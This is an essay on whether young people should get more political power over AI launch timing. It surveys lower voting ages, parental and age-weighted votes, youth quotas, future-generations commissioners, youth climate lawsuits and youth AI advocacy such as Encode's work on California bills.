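Young adults can vote, but older people outvote them, by roughly three to one in the 2026 midterms. The imbalance may grow as populations age. *The Disfranchisement of the Elderly, and Other Attempts to Secure Intergenerational Justice* (Van Parijs, 1998) reports that the median age of Belgians entitled to vote was 41 in 1980 and 45 by the late 1990s, and that forecasts put it at 56 by 2050.

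Young people also live longest with the results of a vote. Angell (2024) points out in *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?* that one parliament's decisions limit what later parliaments can do, as Britain's vote to leave the European Union did. Someone with decades to live therefore has a stake in today's election that lasts well beyond the next one. An AI catastrophe would be an extreme case, because no later parliament could undo it.

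No one could compensate the victims of human extinction either, because no one would be left to pay or receive the money. By contrast, if a pension reform treats young workers badly, a later government can cut their taxes.

### The case against

Old and ill people also have little time to wait. More than half of today's 80-year-olds would die during a ten-year delay in AI, and nobody could compensate them either. A public body that represented only the young would leave out the people with the most to lose from waiting, including 30-year-olds with fatal diseases.

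Equal votes also show that citizens have equal standing. Klemperer objects in *An egalitarian answer to gerontocracy* that giving some people extra votes treats their contributions as more valuable and turns elections into a tool for producing a chosen result. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, whom Angell quotes, reply that equal votes can be disrespectful when some voters have far more at stake than others.

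Young people also disagree among themselves, so someone who claims to speak for them on AI may represent only some of them. In the 2010 British election, voters aged 18 to 24 split almost evenly between the three main parties, according to Bidadanure's *Better Procedures for Fairer Outcomes*. In the 2024 European election, the first in which Germans could vote at 16, the centre-right and the far right each won about a sixth of the votes of Germans under 25, and the Greens won about a ninth.

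Finally, everyone passes through every age. Bidadanure quotes the philosopher Axel Gosseries, who says of unequal treatment by age that "everyone's turn will come". For example, a 17-year-old who is too young to vote this year can vote next year.

Like Daniels's case for age rules in medicine, this argument fails for the launch of superintelligence because the launch happens only once. A 17-year-old who has no say before it won't get one later. The same objection applies to taking votes away from the elderly. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, describes an argument that this would be fair if phased in properly, because everyone eventually becomes elderly. But today's 80-year-olds never had extra votes when they were young, so nothing would make up for losing influence just before the launch.

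### A lower voting age

The simplest reform is to let 16-year-olds vote. Austria has done so in national elections since 2007, as Tremmel and Wilhelm note, and Malta followed in 2018. Scotland allowed it for the 2014 independence referendum and then for elections to its own parliament. In July 2025, the British government announced plans to do the same for all UK elections.

Letting 16-year-olds vote has gone better than critics feared. The usual objections are that they know too little and won't turn out. After the Scottish referendum, 75% of 16- and 17-year-olds told the Electoral Commission that they had voted, compared with 54% of those aged 18 to 24. People often say they voted when they didn't, but that is true of both groups. Jan Eichhorn and Christine Huebner later found that Scots who had been able to vote at 16 were still voting at higher rates in their twenties than people who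 had to wait until 18.

In Austria, Markus Wagner, David Johann and Sylvia Kritzinger found that voters under 18 were about as good as older voters at choosing parties that matched their views.

There is much less evidence that votes at 16 have changed policy. The closest good study looked at American laws that let people register before they are old enough to vote. Graziella Bertocchi and colleagues found in 2020 that these laws raised turnout among the young and moved state spending towards higher education. Politicians therefore seem to respond when more young people vote, at least on something students clearly want.

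Lowering the voting age to 16 would probably have little effect on AI, because there are so few 16- and 17-year-olds. Adding them to the American electorate would lower the median age of people old enough to vote from about 48 to about 47. In the timing model with a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, that would lengthen the median person's preferred delay by about six months.

Compulsory voting would do more to close the gap in turnout. Klemperer cites an estimate that people aged 65 and over were almost twice as likely as those under 25 to vote in Britain's 2024 election. Where voting is compulsory, as in Australia and Belgium, young people turn out at nearly the same rate as old people, and each voter still has one vote. But children would still have no vote, and old people would still outnumber young adults in ageing countries.

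### Votes cast by parents

The demographer Paul Demeny suggested in 1986 that parents should vote on behalf of their children until the children come of age. He mentioned the idea only briefly, at the end of an article about low birth rates, but people now call it Demeny voting. It would increase the number of votes available in the United States by just over a quarter.

*Family Voting as a Solution to Low Fertility* (Jäger, 2018) traces parental voting to France around 1850, where early supporters wanted fathers to vote on behalf of the whole household, including their wives. A French bill in 1923 would have given women the vote and let fathers cast their children's votes, but parliament dissolved before deciding on it. In Germany, cross-party groups of legislators proposed parental voting in 2003 and 2008, and the majority rejected it both times.

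Proposals to let parents vote on behalf of their children differ mainly over which parent would cast the vote. Van Parijs lists proposals that would give the child's vote to the father, to the mother, or half to each. Others would have fathers vote for sons and mothers for daughters. He found only one case of a government trying anything similar. Between the world wars, fathers of at least four children had a second vote in the French protectorates of Tunisia and Morocco.

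More recently, Hungary's government considered giving extra votes to mothers of young children, according to The Irish Times' *More votes mooted in Hungary for mothers*, but the country's 2011 constitution did not include them. In the United States, Kleinfeld and Sachs support the idea and argue that parents already represent their children in almost every other legal matter, according to National Catholic Register's *Should Parents Vote on Behalf of Their Kids?*

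Critics of letting parents vote on behalf of their children say that parents would vote twice for what they want themselves. A secret ballot makes this impossible to check. People without children would also have less influence than parents.

Kamijo, Hizen and Saijo (2015), in *Hearing the voice of future generations*, tested how people use such votes. They put 111 Japanese students into groups of three, in which two students were the present generation and the third was the future generation. The first two voted on how to share out real money:

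| Choice | Each present member gets | The future member gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 700 yen | 300 yen |
| B | 500 yen | 500 yen |
| C | 300 yen | 700 yen |

Some groups played for twice these amounts. In the first round, each present member had one vote. In the second, one present member had an extra vote and instructions to use it on behalf of the future member, though nobody enforced this. The share of votes for choice A did not change significantly.

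About half of the students who had voted selfishly in the first round used their extra vote for the future member. But of the 18 students who had voted for B or C and did not receive an extra vote, 10 switched to A. They may have felt that someone else was now looking after the future member, or that they needed to defend their own share.

The experiment was small, and the students were not voting for their own children. Choice A also gave the group the most money in total, so some may have chosen it for that reason. Even so, the result suggests that giving parents extra votes to protect their children could carry a risk for AI policy, because a childless 70-year-old who now worries about young people might then feel free to vote for an early launch.

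Parents would also have divided loyalties on AI. A 45-year-old woman may have a 15-year-old daughter who would gain from a long delay and an 80-year-old father who might die during a short one. Demeny voting would give her an extra vote for her daughter but none for her father.

### Votes weighted by age

Some reformers would make the number of votes each adult has depend on age. In 1970, Douglas Stewart proposed in an American magazine that everyone should lose the vote at retirement or at 70, whichever came first. Van Parijs discusses gentler schemes, including one that would give people an extra vote for each 25 years they could still expect to live. Americans would start with three votes at 18, drop to two at about 27 and have one from about 55.

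If this scheme used each group's own life expectancy, people who already had shorter lives would lose political power as well. At American death rates in the 1990s, white men could expect another 50 years of life until they were 24, but black men only until they were 16, so black men would never have received the third vote. Van Parijs finds this unacceptable and says any such scheme should use the same ages for everyone.

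The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested exploring a voting system that gives people aged 18 to 27 six votes each and one fewer for each decade after that, down to a single vote from age 68. This would lower the age of the median American voter from 55 to 40. In the timing model with a 50% risk, the winning delay would then rise from about 14 years to about 23.

MacAskill argues that the system would be fair because everyone would have the same votes at the same ages. It would also favour people who die young, who now cast fewer votes over their lives. To make the change acceptable to older voters, he suggests agreeing on it now and starting it in twenty years. That delay might work for pensions but could be too long for superintelligence. Starting at once, though, would be unfair to today's old people, who never had the six votes.

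Angell defends weighted votes on different grounds, arguing that people should have a say in proportion to how much a decision affects them, and that younger people usually feel the effects of an election for longer. In *Too old to vote?*, Poama and Volacu (2023) examine the complaint that older citizens have too much influence. They reject age-weighted voting, partly because it would be hard to measure how much each decision affects each person.

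If the risk of an AI launch starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, waiting ten years raises a 20-year-old's chance of living to see a successful launch by about as much as it lowers an 80-year-old's. If success would give either of them 1,400 more years of life, they have almost exactly the same amount at stake, on opposite sides, so Angell's principle would give them equal votes on whether to wait.

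If success added only 20 years, the same delay would raise the 20-year-old's life expectancy by about 19 years and hardly change the 80-year-old's. Under the principle, the young would then get nearly all the votes. So age is a good guide to a person's stake in AI only if the medical benefit is modest.

Van Parijs raises a further doubt about taking votes from old people, which is that they may judge the distant future more fairly because they have little to gain or lose personally. When the Swiss voted in 1990 on whether to give up nuclear power, support fell from 64% among people under 30 to 32% among those in their fifties, but it was 46% among people over 60. One referendum is weak evidence, and people under 30 still gave the proposal the most support.

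All these reforms face a political problem that Van Parijs takes from the sociologist Claus Offe. If most voters want to protect the young, they can do so without changing the voting system, and if they don't, they won't vote to change it. Van Parijs answers that a majority may want to protect the young now but fear that later majorities won't, and that people can support the same reform for different reasons.

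### Seats for young people

Some countries reserve places in parliament for young people or require parties to nominate them. ACE Project, an online guide to elections, lists Kenya, Rwanda, Tunisia and Uganda among the countries that have used youth quotas. IPU's *Youth participation in national parliaments* (2021) found such quotas in the laws of only nine countries. In 2023, 2.8% of the world's legislators were under 30, according to Youth Democracy Cohort's *Enhancing Youth Representation in Zimbabwe Through Effective Quotas*.

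Bidadanure doubts that an absence of young legislators is unfair in the way an absence of women is, since people gain experience as they age and can stand for office later. She defends youth quotas mainly for their results. Young members could raise problems that older ones have not faced and challenge false ideas about young people. When she was writing, the French government denied its minimum income to most people under 25, and politicians often defended this by saying the payments would make them lazy. Bidadanure thinks that more young legislators might have resisted the policy more strongly.

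She also accepts the main objection, which Van Parijs makes too. Young legislators need votes from the same ageing electorate as older ones, so they may make the same promises. Legislators in a few reserved seats can put a subject on the agenda, but they are too few to win a vote. Uganda, for example, reserves five seats for young people in a parliament of more than 500.

Even a few members of a public body dealing with AI who expected to be alive in 2080 might ask useful questions about long-term risk. But younger people are not necessarily more cautious, since the heads of the leading AI companies are fairly young and are not planning long delays.

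Van Parijs describes a stronger version in which young voters would elect their own representatives, and laws on long-term questions would need a majority of those representatives as well as of the whole parliament. This veto could easily backfire in AI policy. Companies don't generally need a new law before they launch a system, so the veto could block new restrictions but could not stop a launch.

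### Commissioners for future generations

A government can appoint a guardian to speak for people who can't vote, instead of changing who votes. Van Parijs thinks such a guardian could be useful even without the power to overrule politicians. People of different ages may agree about what is fair but disagree about the facts, and a guardian with good evidence could challenge beliefs that suit the people who hold them. This argument applies well to AI, because much of the dispute is about how likely a catastrophe is and how quickly safety work could reduce that risk.

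The best-known example is in Wales, where a 2015 law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. A Future Generations Commissioner advises them and reviews their work. Public bodies must publish a response to the commissioner's recommendations, but the commissioner can't overrule them.

The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a £1.4 billion motorway around Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cited the road's cost and environmental damage. Howe's objections probably strengthened the case against it, but many others opposed it, so the decision doesn't show what her office could have achieved alone.

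Hungary's version, a parliamentary commissioner for future generations, had more power. From 2008, the commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, could investigate complaints, take part in court cases and call for harmful projects to stop. His office dealt with hundreds of complaints, mostly about pollution and planning. When a new constitution took effect in 2012, the government merged the post into a general ombudsman's office, where a deputy with weaker powers took over the work.

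Israel's parliament created a similar commission in 2001. It could delay bills by asking for time to examine them, and legislators let it lapse after 2006, partly because they resented the interference. Of the three offices, only the one with the least power to obstruct a government survived, though three cases are too few to prove a rule.

The Welsh and Hungarian offices dealt mainly with plans that needed public money or official permission, whereas private companies build the most capable AI. A commissioner for AI would therefore have little to review unless the law required companies to seek approval before launching a system.

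If it did, a review could state how a launch and a delay would each affect people of different ages, including those who would die during the delay. That would protect the young without ignoring the old. It would also force the government to publish its estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

### Young people in court

Young people who can't vote can still go to court, usually with an adult acting for them. The main test cases have been about climate change.

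In Germany, a group of mostly young people challenged the 2019 climate law, which set emissions targets only up to 2030. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in March 2021 that the law was partly unconstitutional. It reasoned that if the country used up most of its remaining carbon budget by 2030, later cuts would have to be severe enough to restrict the freedom of people who were young in 2021. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target from a 55% cut to a 65% cut and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

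Sixteen young people in Montana won a narrower victory. State law barred officials from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed the environmental effects of projects such as coal mines. In August 2023 a judge ruled that this violated the state constitution's right to a clean and healthful environment, and Montana's Supreme Court agreed in December 2024. The legislature rewrote the rules in 2025 but did not let officials refuse permits because of these reviews. The case changed what officials must examine, but it is not clear that it has reduced emissions.

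The federal case, *Juliana v. United States*, failed without reaching a full trial. Twenty-one young people sued in 2015, arguing that the government had endangered them by supporting fossil fuels. In 2020 an appeals court accepted much of their evidence about climate change but ruled that judges had no power to order the national energy plan the plaintiffs wanted. The US Supreme Court refused to revive the case in March 2025.

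Courts can protect old people as well. In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an association of older Swiss women in a climate case. The women had argued that heatwaves are especially dangerous at their age. On the same day, the court rejected a climate case brought by six young Portuguese people, mainly because they had not first used their own country's courts.

The German ruling is the most relevant to AI because it treated a decision that uses up young people's future options as a harm to them today. But the judges could rely on a carbon budget that scientists had estimated and on a constitutional duty to protect the environment for future generations. No country has agreed on a similar limit for the risk of an AI catastrophe, so a judge would have to choose between estimates of that risk that differ enormously.

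Patients could also sue for faster research, though they would probably struggle too. In 2007 an American appeals court ruled that terminally ill people have no constitutional right to unapproved experimental drugs. If dying patients have no constitutional right to a drug that already exists, they are unlikely to win a right to faster research.

### What young people have won on AI

The best-known youth organisation working on AI is Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded in California in 2020, when she was 15. It began by opposing a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with computer-based risk assessments, and voters rejected the measure. It has since campaigned on issues ranging from fake sexual images to catastrophic risk.

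Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to prepare safety plans and be able to shut their systems down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill that Encode also sponsored. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Encode also joined a broad campaign against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which the US Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

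Encode shared these successes with many older allies. SB 1047 might have delayed a dangerous launch. SB 53 makes it easier to see what companies are doing, but it does not require them to delay a launch.

Young people have few formal positions in AI governance. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025 with 40 experts. Its rules call for regional and gender balance but reserve no seats for the young. Organisations often invite young people to forums and advisory groups, which can make recommendations but not decisions.

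Lawmakers have been far more willing to protect children who use AI:

- **California's SB 243**, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that act as companions. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When they know a user is a minor, they must also provide reminders every three hours to take a break and try to prevent sexual content.
- **The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act** of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and sets heavier penalties when the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, websites have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.
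- **Italy's AI law** of September 2025 requires parental consent before children under 14 can use AI.

In October 2025, Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said the bill might lead to a total ban on minors using the chatbots.

Such laws address dangers parents can already see, which helps explain their popularity. They protect children as users of AI but give them no say over how soon companies build more capable systems. A company could obey all three and still launch superintelligence next year. At most, the laws add some costs and reduce income from young customers.

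### Whether more power for the young would slow AI

If young people voted only to lengthen their own lives, giving them more power would usually slow AI. Their actual opinions suggest a much smaller effect.

The Annenberg survey of June and July 2026 allows a rough test of MacAskill's weights, which give six votes to the youngest adults and one to the oldest. About 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area, and the weights would raise that to only about 63%. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI would stay at about 68%. Pew found almost the same opinion on the speed of AI at every age, so the weights would make little difference to that result. In YouGov's May poll, older people were the most likely to say AI was moving too fast, so extra votes for the young would slightly reduce the majority for caution.

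Demeny voting might even reduce support for regulation. Most parents of young children are between 30 and 49, and people in that age group were the least likely to say the government had done too little. They might answer differently if they were voting for their children, but no survey has asked them to answer on their children's behalf.

Voting reforms would matter more if opinions later divided by age, for example because a treatment for ageing seemed close and older voters began to demand it. Until then, the rules for launching AI probably matter more than the ages of the voters. A law that barred any launch until independent tests showed a low probability of catastrophe would protect a 10-year-old even if nobody under 50 had voted for it, though some 80-year-olds would die during the delay.
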